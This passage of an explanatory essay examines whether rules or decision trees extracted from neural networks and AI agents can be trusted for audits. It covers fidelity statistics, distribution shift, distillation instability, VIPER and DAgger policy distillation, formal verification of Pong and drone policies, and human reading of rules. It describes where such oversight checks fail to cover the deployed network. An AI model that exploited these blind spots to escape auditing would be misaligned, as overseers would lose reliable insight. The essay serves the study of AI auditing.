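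Some measures expose this. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which tests whether simple rules reproduce networks that make predictions from tables of data, requires an average Cohen's kappa of at least 0.8. Kappa discounts the agreement that two classifiers would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A rule that approves everything would match the invoice agent's decisions 99.8 percent of the time even if the agent picked its 20 refusals at random. The observed agreement equals the agreement expected by chance, so kappa is zero.

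An auditor can also break fidelity down by rule. *ReasonX* (2026), a tool for reasoning about decision trees, does this by attaching a figure to each leaf. This helps an auditor find an unreliable rule, but it wouldn't help here because the only rule matches the agent's decisions 99.8 percent of the time. The most direct check is the share of the agent's refusals that the rules reproduce, which here is zero out of 20.

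Extracted rules with a perfect fidelity score can still disagree with the original model on untested inputs. If the true rate of disagreement is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 3,000 tests, this chance is 5 percent when p is about 0.1 percent. A perfect score on 3,000 tests therefore shows, at 95 percent confidence, only that the rate is no higher than about 0.1 percent.

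Even a low disagreement rate matters when an agent makes many decisions. At 0.1 percent per decision, a run of 1,000 independent decisions has a 63 percent chance of at least one disagreement (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Reducing that chance to 5 percent requires a rate of about 0.005 percent per decision, and establishing that rate takes roughly 58,000 tests without a disagreement.

Real decisions are rarely independent. An agent that meets one odd invoice from a supplier will probably meet several, so disagreements occur in fewer runs than the formula predicts, with more in each of those runs. Test cases cluster too, so 3,000 invoices from ten suppliers provide much less evidence than 3,000 invoices that each come from a different supplier.

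The same arithmetic applies to frauds alone, but enough examples are harder to collect. To show that the rules miss at most 0.1 percent of the invoices that the agent refuses, an auditor needs 3,000 refusals with no misses. If the agent refuses two invoices per thousand, the auditor must collect 1.5 million invoices. Inventing suspicious invoices and running the agent on them would take much less work, but the score would then measure fidelity on the invented invoices. Some disagreements also matter more than others, which is why the theory behind VIPER weights a policy's decisions by their consequences.

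### When the inputs change

A fidelity score always depends on the choice of test cases. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes this explicit by treating an explanation as a simpler model that answers questions about a complex one. Anyone judging the explanation has to choose a distribution of questions and can ask only finitely many of them. If the cases that arise in use come from a different distribution, both terms on the right of the bound can grow, and the old score no longer limits either.

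In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested how a simplified copy of a network behaves when the inputs change. They used small transformers, the type of network behind language models, and began with a task that has a known solution. The networks read sequences of brackets of 20 types, nested up to ten deep, and had to predict each closing bracket, which requires finding the most recent bracket that is still open.

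The networks had two layers and were trained on 200,000 sequences. Friedman and colleagues used four test sets. One contained familiar structures, which were patterns of opening and closing seen in training but with different bracket types. Two contained new structures, one in short sequences and one in long ones, and the fourth contained deeper nesting than any in training. They scored only closing brackets at least ten positions from the matching opening bracket. The original networks were perfect on familiar structures, nearly perfect on new ones, and about 75 percent accurate on deeper nesting.

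They then simplified the second layer's attention, the mechanism by which a transformer decides which earlier positions to use. Each position has a list of numbers called a query and another called a key, and the network draws mostly on the positions whose keys best match the current query. Friedman and colleagues simplified this in three ways:

- They sorted the queries and keys from 1,000 training sequences into clusters and replaced each new one with the centre of the nearest cluster. Giles and Omlin's method of extracting state machines groups hidden values in a similar way.
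- They found the directions in which the queries and keys vary most, using a technique called singular value decomposition, and discarded the rest.
- They made the network use only the single best-matching position. This change requires no data.

On familiar structures, four dimensions were enough for the simplified network to make almost exactly the same predictions as the original. On new structures, its predictions differed from the original's considerably more often, even though the original was still nearly perfect. Clustering showed the same pattern. An auditor who relied on either simplified copy would have underestimated how well the original network handles new structures.

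The copy that used only the best match erred in the other direction. It was faithful on both familiar and new structures, but slightly more accurate than the original on deeper nesting. An auditor who had seen it pass the test on new structures would have overestimated the network's accuracy on deeper nesting.

The errors suggest why the copies diverge. The eight-dimensional copy did badly on brackets nested 11 and 12 deep, which the original often handled correctly. Friedman and colleagues think the simplified queries and keys preserve coarse features, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, and lose finer ones. The coarse features are enough for the easier familiar cases. Fitting the simplification to more varied data might help, but it could still lose a feature that the network represents weakly, even one that matters a lot in unusual cases. Towell and Shavlik's rules can lose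 inputs in much the same way.

In a second experiment, on computer code, Friedman and colleagues trained larger, four-layer transformers to predict the next character in Java functions, then simplified one attention head (one of several attention units in a layer) at a time. Where the original model predicted the character correctly, the simplified copies matched it more often in Java than in JavaScript, PHP or Go. The researchers found no such gap for Java functions with deeper nesting, perhaps because code written by people contains other clues to which bracket comes next.

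The gap was widest for closing brackets and for names that appeared earlier in the function. Simplifying one head reduced agreement on repeated names to 75 percent in Java and to as little as 61 percent in the other languages. This head seems to copy earlier text, which depends on finding exactly the right position.

These experiments are indirect evidence about extracted rules, because they involve small networks and Friedman and colleagues simplified only one part at a time, without producing rules. Rules usually discard more detail than these simplified copies did, so they probably would not hold up better on new inputs.

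Later work agrees with this. Eshbaugh trained a network on California house prices using only the middle 80 percent of areas by income, and again fitted a linear formula to its outputs. Fidelity, measured as the share of variation in the network's outputs that the formula reproduced, was about 0.65 in the middle range and 0.29 in the poorest tenth. In the richest tenth it was still about 0.65, even though both models had become much less accurate. The network's typical error rose from 0.52 in the middle range to 0.93 in the richest tenth. The formula's error there was 0.84, lower than the network's, although it had been clearly higher in the middle range.

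*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports a more controlled test on a small network. As the inputs moved further from the training data, a fixed explanation of the network's internal values became steadily less faithful, while one that adapted to the change stayed accurate. Adaptation looks promising for monitoring over months, but a guardrail has to handle the first unfamiliar case before anyone can adapt the explanation.

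Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend testing an explanation on inputs altered to preserve the supposed mechanism and break the shortcuts that could imitate it. If, according to the rules, an agent refuses invoices because of changed bank details, the auditor could change the details on otherwise ordinary invoices. This would test the rules much harder than another thousand invoices from the same month.

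### Different rules from the same network

An auditor who runs the same extraction program twice may get two different sets of rules. Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022) measured how often this happens in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*. They trained a random forest (a model that combines the votes of many decision trees) on medical data, then distilled that same forest 100 times. Each time, they generated 1,000 new cases, ran the forest on them, and fitted a small tree or a list of up to three rules to its answers. They counted two trees as the same if both tested the same features in the same places, even if the thresholds differed.

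| Data and type of model | Most common structure, 1,000 cases | Most common structure, up to 100,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Breast X-rays, tree | 44% | 100% |
| Breast X-rays, rule list | 21% | 94% |
| Breast cell images, tree | 11% | 94% |
| Breast cell images, rule list | 33% | 100% |

With 1,000 cases, the most common tree for the cell images appeared in only 11 of the 100 runs. The extra cases in the last column mostly cured the problem. The number needed depends on how close the best candidates are. To choose reliably between two, it takes more than

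2z²σ²/d²

cases, where d is the average difference in how well they match the forest, σ is how much that difference varies from case to case, and z is 1.64 for 95 percent confidence. If σ is 0.3 and d is 0.01, about 4,900 cases are enough. If d is only 0.001, it takes about 490,000.

Many of the competing trees are nearly equivalent. The two most common trees for the X-rays differ only in one test near the bottom, which checks whether the patient is 30 to 45 in one tree and 45 to 60 in the other. For the cell images, the competing trees test the radius, perimeter or area of cell nuclei, which are usually correlated. Rules that look different can therefore make almost the same decisions. They would pass a consistency check, which compares only the classifications, but still give an auditor different reasons for them.

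Fidelity does not reveal this instability. In *Approximation Trees*, Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018) repeatedly distilled one forest, trained on simulated data, into a tree, allowing up to 10,000, 100,000 or a million generated cases for each test in the tree. The trees agreed with the forest about 95 percent of the time, and raising the limit barely changed that. But every repetition produced the same tree only when the limit was a million. *Approximation Trees* also notes that instability matters less if the tree replaces the original model, because the tree then describes how the system actually decides, even if chance determined some of its tests. If the tree has to explain the original model, it needs to be reproducible.

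Copies with similar scores can also decide differently. In *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026) trained networks to imitate other networks from their outputs alone, then made thousands of variants of each copy by randomly switching off a few units. On US census data, most variants agreed with the original network more than 90 percent of the time. When the task was predicting income, even the mildest changes produced a variant that disagreed with the unaltered copy on about 8 to 10 percent of people.

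Baltz and colleagues also report that 20 to 100 percent of people got a different prediction from at least one variant. That figure is less alarming than it sounds, because with 5,000 variants almost everyone will get a different prediction from at least one. In the task where it reached 100 percent, each mildly altered variant disagreed with the copy about at most a tiny share of people. The copies were also networks, so the percentages don't apply directly to rules.

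Retraining the agent adds another source of variation, which generating more cases cannot remove. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that many networks can perform a task equally well with different internal workings, so even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only one of them. Rules extracted in March may no longer describe the agent after the company retrains it in April, even if its accuracy has not changed.

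### Rudin's objection

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the Duke University computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that high-stakes decisions should use readable models from the start, because explanations of opaque ones "must be wrong". If an explanation matched the original model completely, nobody would need the original. If it matches 90 percent of the time, it is wrong 10 percent of the time, and a user who can't tell which explanations are wrong can't trust any of them. Anyone looking for faults also has to check two models instead of one.

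This is too strong as a claim about all explanations. The three rules for the invoice agent match it exactly, although Rudin would reply that such a simple agent was readable anyway. Lal and Mithal's list of 12,802 rules is a harder case, because it is exact but unreadable. The argument applies best to the explanations most auditors want, which are short enough to read and describe a complex network.

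Rudin also objects that even with a perfect fidelity score, two models can reach the same outputs for different reasons. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data, so a model that used race could match many of its predictions. Similarly, an invoice agent might refuse fraudulent requests because the bank details changed, while the rules extracted from it refuse them because the e-mail sounds urgent. The agent and the rules would agree until a fraudulent request came in a calm e-mail.

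Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that an accurate scientific model and a faithful explanation of it do not together show that the world works as the explanation describes. Neither accuracy nor faithfulness tests that. The bound does not show how the world works either, because it only adds up two rates of wrong outputs. An auditor who learns that an agent relies on urgent wording still needs other evidence that urgent wording is a sign of fraud.

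Researchers who study the internals of networks also haven't resolved whether a simple copy shares the original's mechanisms, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls the "proxy fidelity problem". *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* partly addresses this by accepting a rule only if it also passes a test that alters the network's internals. This excludes rules that match the outputs but depend on mechanisms they don't mention.

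Several philosophers have defended approximate explanations. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, argues that they can be useful even though they are imperfect and work differently from the original model. The ideal gas law falsely treats molecules as if they did not interact, but students still learn something true about gases from it. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, observes that science has never required strict fidelity to the truth. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, cite an experiment in which radiologists working with an AI system were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions when the system highlighted the relevant parts of the X-ray. They acknowledge other studies in which explanations made such teams perform worse.

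These replies depend on knowing where the approximation fails. Engineers, for example, know at roughly what pressures the gas law breaks down. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) explicitly defends approximations on the condition that users remain aware of where they depart from the original. According to *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), researchers generally neither tested their approximations properly nor worked out where they applied. Friedman and colleagues' results suggest that an approximation can fail just beyond the familiar test cases, where a fidelity score would not reveal the failure. For an audit, the philosophers' case supports using extracted rules to suggest what to test on the agent itself, but gives much less support to approving the agent because the rules look safe.

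Rudin's alternative is attractive where it is available. Three rules that use only age and the number of past crimes predict rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, which requires more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin argues that products like COMPAS survive partly because few people would pay for three rules they could apply themselves. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes Rudin's proposal that nobody should deploy an opaque model for decisions that deeply affect people's lives unless they can prove that no readable model is similarly accurate.

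Rudin's evidence comes mainly from data with meaningful, ready-made features, such as age or the number of previous arrests. An agent that reads e-mails and writes code does not get its inputs in this form. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* takes a step in her direction by making every output pass through a library of concepts chosen before training. This makes it easier to see which concepts contributed to an output, but it does not produce a short list of rules that could replace the model.

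## Can a policy distilled into a decision tree be proved safe?

Given an exact model of how the environment responds to each action, a computer can sometimes prove that a small decision tree will never let a certain kind of accident happen, from any starting point in the model. This is called verification, and it covers cases that no test has tried. But the proof applies to the tree, which must first do the agent's job well enough to be worth using. Producing such a tree is harder than copying a classifier, because a policy's actions affect the situations it faces next.

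### Copying a policy

A classifier's mistake on one invoice doesn't affect the next invoice, but when a copy of a driving policy steers slightly wrong, it has to continue from a slightly different position. If the original policy never drifted, the training data contain no examples of how to get back. The copy is then more likely to make another mistake and move even further from the situations it was trained on.

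Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, saw this happen in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space. They trained a simple controller to imitate a human player's steering, and it kept falling off the track. Recording more of the human's laps did not help, because they were very similar and did not show how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The controller trained to copy it often got stuck right against an obstacle.

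Suppose a run has T steps, and the copy chooses the wrong action in a share ε of the states that the original policy visits. Each mistake can lead to mistakes at every later step, so the copy could make up to T²ε mistakes per run, compared with about Tε if mistakes didn't affect later steps. For 100 steps and an error rate of 1 percent, that means up to 100 mistakes instead of about one. Ross and colleagues cite an example in which a copy continues a sequence using its own previous output. If it errs 1 percent of the time when the previous output is correct, their formula gives about 29 mistakes in 100 steps.

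Their remedy is DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), which collects training data from the states the copy visits. The original policy is called the teacher.

1. Run the teacher, and record the states it visits and the action it takes in each.
2. Train a copy on these examples.
3. Run the copy and record the states it reaches.
4. Look up what the teacher would have done in each of those states.
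5. Add these examples to the earlier ones, train a new copy on all of them, and go back to step 3.

After a fixed number of rounds, the algorithm returns the copy that did best in validation. DAgger collects new cases by running the copy, rather than generating them as Trepan does. In the racing game, each round added one lap, or about 1,000 examples, and after 15 rounds the copy no longer fell off the track.

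With DAgger, the loss compared with the teacher is at most about uTε, where ε is the error rate in states that the copies visit and u is the largest loss one wrong action can cause if the teacher takes over straight afterwards. If the teacher can always recover within a few steps, u is small and the loss grows only in proportion to T. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the run, as is true of many mistakes that matter for safety, u can be as large as T and the guarantee is no better than before.

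### Weighting the costly decisions

VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, adapts DAgger to produce decision trees and to take account of how much each mistake costs. It suits teachers trained by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as possible. Many such networks estimate a quantity called Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s and then following the teacher. V(s) is the same quantity for the teacher's own choice of action. The cost of taking a instead is therefore

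V(s) − Q(s, a).

Bastani and colleagues prove that the total of these losses over a run of the copy equals, on average, the teacher's reward minus the copy's.

VIPER follows the steps of DAgger but resamples the examples before it trains each tree. A state's chance of selection is proportional to V(s) − min Q(s, a), the difference in value between the best and worst actions there. Suppose the best and worst actions are worth 10 and 9.9 in one state, and 10 and 0 in another. The second state will appear about 100 times as often in the resampled data, so the tree-growing program will use more branches to get that state right. Bastani and colleagues proved a performance guarantee for a more general version of the method, but it does not cover decision trees, which lack a mathematical property that the proof requires.

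Their Theorem 2.3 gives an example in which agreement with the teacher is badly misleading. In one version, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor with 99 positions on each side and has 300 steps. A treasure worth 300 lies below the second-to-last position on the left, and the far right end is worth 299.5. The teacher walks left until it is above the treasure and then steps down.

- A policy that always goes left makes the same choice as the teacher in 99 of its 100 decisions. Its one mistake is to walk past the treasure, so it earns nothing.
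- A policy that always goes right agrees with the teacher only once in 100 decisions, at the far end, where there is only one way to go. It earns 299.5.

The cost formula ranks the two policies correctly. A step to the right has zero cost as long as the teacher could still turn round and reach the treasure in time, and only the step into the right-hand end has a nonzero cost, of 0.5. Walking past the treasure has a cost of 300.

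VIPER's weights are cruder than this formula because they use the worst action in each state instead of the action the copy takes. In the corridor, trying to step down where there is no way down ends the run with no reward. Every position except the two ends therefore gets the same weight, and the weighting would not favour the better policy. The theorem is a good argument against using agreement as the target, but it doesn't show that VIPER always avoids the problem.

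The corridor is artificial, but *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) reports something similar for a simulated taxi. A language model wrote the weights of small networks that controlled the taxi, and a program called a model checker calculated the probability that each network would meet a requirement. In one experiment, the taxi had to complete two jobs without carrying a passenger with less than four units of fuel. One network chose an optimal action in 98.4 percent of states but had no chance of meeting the requirement. In another experiment, the taxi only had to complete both jobs, and two networks that chose optimally in 39 percent of states succeeded every time because their mistakes were in states that didn't affect the result.

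### Proofs about Pong

Trees are easier to check than networks because each leaf covers a simple region of the possible inputs and always gives the same action. A proof about a single decision needs only one case per leaf. A ReLU network also divides its inputs into regions, but each unit can be on or off, so *n* units can produce up to 2ⁿ combinations.

Bastani and colleagues first tried VIPER on the Atari game Pong, using numbers describing the ball and the paddle instead of the screen image. The teacher was a network with a perfect average score of 21. VIPER produced a 769-node tree that also scored 21, while DAgger needed 7,967 nodes to reach that score.

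They then measured the tree's robustness, meaning how far the inputs can move from a given state before the tree's action changes. For each leaf with a different action, a standard calculation finds the nearest point in that leaf's region, and the distance to the closest of these points is the robustness. This took just under 3 seconds for each of five randomly chosen states. They also ran Reluplex, then a leading tool for verifying networks, on a Pong network at the same five states. It took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds on four of them and timed out after an hour on the fifth.

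Tools for verifying networks have improved since then. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) covers many newer ones, including a successor to Reluplex, although exact checks can still take exponential time in the worst case. Robustness is also a weak property, since a policy that always moves the paddle up is perfectly robust but loses nearly every point.

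Proving that a tree plays well requires the rules by which the ball and paddle move. Bastani and colleagues did not have these for the Atari game, so they wrote a toy version. In it, the ball bounces off the walls and the paddle without losing speed, and the player loses if the paddle misses the ball at the bottom of the screen. They trained a network that averaged the maximum score of 250 steps over 50 test games. VIPER distilled this network into a tree with 31 nodes, which also played perfectly.

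Test games can't show that the tree never loses, because the ball has infinitely many possible starting positions and a game could go on forever. The proof handles endless games by covering just one cycle of play. The screen is 20 units high and the ball moves at least one unit up or down per step, so it needs at most 40 steps to go down and come back up. If every ball that starts in the upper half returns there within 40 steps, the same argument applies to every later cycle, and the player never loses.

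The proof can cover infinitely many positions because the ball's movement and the tree's choices both follow linear formulas within each region. Bastani and colleagues could therefore write the 40 steps as one logical formula. They used Z3, a general-purpose solver, to look for a ball that starts in the upper half and fails to return. If no such ball exists, the tree never loses.

Z3 found a counterexample. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and may miss it. The original network did not have this fault, so distillation had introduced it. The tree's perfect test score did not reveal it.

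Bastani and colleagues found two repairs. By examining the losing game, they identified a region where the tree took a clearly bad action, and they added a test at the top of the tree that chooses a safer action there. The other repair was to lengthen the paddle from 8 units to 9, leaving the tree unchanged. After each repair, the solver proved in less than five seconds that the player could no longer lose.

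This is a strong result for anyone who plans to use the tree in place of the network. The proof exposed a fault that testing had missed, and the tree was simple enough to correct by hand. We learn much less about the network from it. The network did not have the tree's fault, but Bastani and colleagues point out that they cannot tell whether it has others.

They had to make more compromises with cart-pole, a standard problem in which a moving cart must keep a pole upright. A tree with one test and two leaves got a perfect score. Z3 proved that the pole stays up, but only for the first ten time steps and under a linear approximation of the physics that is accurate while the pole is nearly upright.

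Bastani and colleagues also wanted to prove stability, meaning that the system returns to its goal after a small disturbance. The reward only required the pole not to fall, so the network and the tree distilled from it both had perfect scores without being stable. They got a stable tree by distilling a classical controller designed for stability instead, but the proof used an approximation of the physics and covered only small disturbances.

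### How well do the trees perform?

Later experiments cast doubt on VIPER's size advantage over DAgger. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on the original Atari version of Pong. According to the paper, Bastani and colleagues had used their own implementation of the game. For a given number of nodes, trees from DAgger and from VIPER's weighted version of it performed about equally well on average.

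Kohler and colleagues suggest three possible reasons. The teacher's estimates of Q may have been poor, which would make the weights unreliable. They also used trees that can test the difference between two inputs, such as the distance between the ball and the paddle, and they limited the number of leaves instead of the depth. VIPER's tenfold saving may depend on the set-up. In their experiments, the kind of test made a bigger difference. On the Atari games, trees that tested one input at a time performed much worse than the teacher, while trees that could also test differences matched or beat it on six of the eight games with only 64 nodes.

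Imitation may also be the wrong way to get a small tree. In *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, Vos and Verwer (2023) searched directly for the tree that earns the most reward, without a teacher. Their method requires a complete model of the environment, and they limited each tree to seven tests. Given two hours of computing time, it found trees that did at least as well as VIPER's in 11 of 13 small environments.

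The difference was large in a game about crossing a frozen lake without falling into holes. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the best possible policy scores 1, VIPER's tree scored 0.19 and the directly optimized tree scored 0.68. The teacher often crossed the right-hand side of the lake, so VIPER used some of the tree's few branches to imitate the teacher there. But the tree was too small to follow the teacher's complicated route, so it never reached that side and would have done better with a simpler route.

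Vos and Verwer's method needs a full model of the environment, which is often unavailable, and it scales poorly with the number of states. In tic-tac-toe, with 2,424 states, VIPER was still well ahead after two hours. However, any proof that a policy stays safe over time also needs a model. In a small environment where such a proof is possible, optimizing the tree directly may therefore be better than distilling it.

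For harder tasks, good trees tend to be large. Bastani and colleagues distilled a policy for half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, into a tree that earned a reward of 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the network. The tree had 9,757 nodes, and they report no proof about it. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) limited their trees to 1,024 leaves, and their trees lost much more reward on such tasks. The table gives the average reward for each policy in five of their ten results.

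| Task | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | 500 | 488 |
| Drive a weak car up a hill | −101 | −102 |
| Land a spacecraft | 149 | 233 |
| Run (half-cheetah) | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walk on two legs | 3,917 | 1,815 |

Ringer and Tokic then shrank the trees. Their main method removes the branches that the policy uses least and keeps the change if the average reward in new test runs stays high enough. This makes sense for readability but is risky for safety, because a branch that prevents a rare accident will hardly ever be used. If the accident doesn't come up in the test runs, removing the branch will look harmless. Anyone who had proved the original tree safe would have to repeat the proof after pruning.

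Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, give an example closer to practical use. Their teacher network controlled a simulated power grid with 14 substations and 20 lines. It could choose from 219 actions, the most useful of which switched equipment between connection points to relieve overloaded lines. They distilled the network into a tree with 100 leaves, using only situations in which at least one line was above 85 percent of its capacity.

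The tree chose the network's preferred action in 78.3 percent of test states, and one of the network's top three in 99.9 percent. As in the corridor, the tree did better than its teacher despite only moderate agreement with it. It kept the grid running for longer, completing 59 of 100 simulated three-week periods, compared with 37 for the network and three for doing nothing. Dmitruka and Freivalds think the tree did better partly because the network was not fully trained and picked its actions with some randomness, whereas the tree always makes the same choice in the same situation.

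The tree performed better on average but was not safe in every respect. In one of the periods it completed, it briefly pushed a line to more than 1.2 times its limit. It also relied mainly on how the grid was connected, whereas the network relied mainly on how heavily each line was loaded. The same connections could occur with quite different loads, so the tree might choose badly. Dmitruka and Freivalds did not attempt a formal proof and recommend treating the tree as a candidate controller, "not a safety-certified system".

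### What a proof covers

A company may want to keep its network and use the tree only to prove that the network is safe. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) tried this with simulated drones that exchange messages while searching a 20-by-20 grid for targets. They distilled each drone's network into a tree with about 1,800 tests, which agreed with the network 97.9 percent of the time. A model checker then calculated that a team of five drones controlled by the trees would have a collision in 0.3 percent of runs, below the study's limit of 1 percent.

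To see what this implies for the networks, imagine starting the trees and the networks from the same position. They behave identically until they first disagree. The networks can therefore have a collision only if the trees do too, or if there is a disagreement at some point in the run. This gives

P(collision with networks) ≤ P(collision with trees) + Hε,

where H is the number of steps in a run and ε is the rate of disagreement per step. With 200 steps and a rate of 2.1 percent, the right-hand side is about 4.2. A probability can never be more than 1, so the bound says nothing at all, as Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge. To guarantee a collision rate below 1 percent, the disagreement rate would have to be about 0.0035 percent, or 600 times lower.

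They therefore simulated 10,000 runs with the original networks and found collisions in 0.2 percent of them. This is reasonable evidence that the networks are about as safe as the trees, at least from the random starting positions simulated. But they could have run the same simulation without distilling anything, so the proof adds little to what is known about the networks.

Even for the trees, the result depends on the model's accuracy. To keep the calculation manageable, Farooq and Iqbal examined two drones at a time and represented the others by statistics from 1,000 earlier runs. They put the worst-case error from these statistics at 1.68 percentage points for a team of seven. They say the total is still well below the 1 percent limit, but this error alone exceeds it. The simulations suggest that the real error is much smaller, though that is again evidence from testing.

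A proof can also stop applying after a small change to the task. Gross took six taxi networks that the model checker had found certain to complete two jobs, and checked them again with three. Four were still certain to succeed, and the other two had no chance. The first check was correct, but it covered only situations that could arise before the second job was finished.

Farooq and Iqbal's trees reached 97.9 percent agreement with features designed for the task, such as the distance to the nearest target, but only 78.2 percent with the drones' raw observations. The proof assumes that the values of the designed features are correct, so it doesn't cover a drone that misjudges a distance. Similarly, a proof about the rule on temporary files would not cover an important file wrongly labelled as temporary.

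In small environments, one can check the network itself instead of the tree. Gross's model checker does this by running the network in every state it can reach, so the result applies to the network that will be used. The largest environment tested had 16,496 states, and the networks had at most two hidden layers of 32 units, which is tiny by current standards.

For larger networks, the most mature tools check one decision at a time. They can show, for example, that a robot will not drive forward when an obstacle is directly ahead, even if its sensors are slightly inaccurate. Marzari and colleagues warn that a policy can pass such checks at every step and still become unsafe over a long run as small errors accumulate. Methods that cover whole runs need a model of the environment and become slower or less precise as runs get longer.

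The safest way to benefit from a proof about a tree is therefore to let the tree control the agent, provided the tree performs well enough and the model is accurate. If the company runs the network instead, the proof doesn't cover the system in use.

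## Can people find faults by reading the rules?

A solver can prove only properties that someone has thought to write down, such as "the player never misses the ball". People who favour readable rules usually hope that a reader will also notice faults nobody had thought to look for. This happened in a medical project in the 1990s, and the case has become a standard argument for readable models.

### The asthma rule

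*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. The plan was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the others as outpatients. On one data set, a neural network had an AUROC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up weighted risk factors. Another program learned if-then rules, which were less accurate than the network but which anyone could read. One rule was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying.

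Doctors on the project thought the pattern was probably real. They regarded asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia, so hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others. A model that used this pattern to send them home would have denied them the care that had kept them alive.

The researchers decided not to use the network because they couldn't tell what other patterns it had learned like the one about asthma, which they knew several ways to correct. They chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could fix this by changing a single weight.

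Fidelity and accuracy scores would not have exposed the asthma rule, because it described the data correctly and the network had probably learned it too. Caruana (2017) points out in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the same pattern would help an insurer estimate how many patients will die. The pattern is dangerous only if a hospital uses it to decide whom to admit. A reader had to know the model's purpose and how hospitals treat asthma to see the fault, and the rules contained neither.

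The case is good evidence that reading rules can reveal a fault, but weaker evidence about rule extraction, because the asthma rule came from a separate program trained on the same patient records, not from the network itself. The researchers inferred that the network must have learned the rule too. This inference was reasonable, and they could have tested it by changing the asthma entry in some records and running the network again.

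The rules also left things out. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the original data sets, covering 14,199 patients, with a newer kind of readable model that draws a separate graph for each risk factor. It was about as accurate as the network. The asthma pattern appeared again, along with two that nobody had recognised in the 1990s. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, since these patients may also get earlier and more intensive care. Caruana believes that the old network had learned the chest-pain pattern too, and that the researchers missed it because the rule-learning program produced no rule about chest pain. If they had corrected the network only for asthma and put it into use, the chest-pain pattern would have remained.

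Rules are readable if a person can work out what they do in a given case, and auditable if a person can find the cases where they do the wrong thing. The asthma rule was both, because it involved one familiar property and its conclusion contradicted what doctors believed. Most experiments on rule reading have tested only readability.

### Following the rules

People can generally follow a short set of rules. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017), 91 percent of users correctly answered a question about a decision tree extracted from a model of diabetes risk. Participants in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) worked faster with a tree or a list of rules than with a simplified neural network, and rated both easier to interpret. They said they would have given up if given the full network.

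The format of the rules makes some difference. Huysmans and colleagues (2011) compared several formats in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*. Users preferred decision tables and were more accurate with them, according to Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*. Yuan, Nov and Bertini (2021) found that some changes to the layout of a rule set strongly affected reading speed but hardly affected accuracy.

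Lage and colleagues ran six experiments to find out what makes rules hard to use. They recruited 900 people online and analysed the answers of the 367 who passed the practice questions and stayed on task. The rules described which meals or medicines suited imaginary aliens, so participants could not rely on prior knowledge. They had to predict the system's recommendation, check a given recommendation, or decide whether it would still be right after one input changed.

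People slowed down most when a rule set introduced new concepts, which are terms defined by a combination of conditions and then used in later rules. Going from one new concept to five added roughly 20 seconds per question. Making the rules longer added about 10 seconds, and repeating the same conditions added a few at most. People took 8 to 13 seconds longer when the rules used named concepts than when each rule spelled out the conditions.

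None of these changes had a clear effect on accuracy, perhaps because Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed. But in the experiments on length, the odds of a correct answer were about a fifth to a quarter as high for questions about a changed input as for simple predictions. Auditors often ask such questions, for example whether the agent would still pay if the bank details had changed.

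People also make mistakes when they work from memory. In *Rules or Weights?* (2026), participants traced a path through a decision tree by comparing each value with a threshold, but some later recalled the wrong property or threshold. Rules can also make people more confident without improving their decisions. In *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025), people who received rule-based explanations scored 2.27 out of 4 before receiving them and 2.23 afterwards, but their confidence rose.

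### Looking for mistakes

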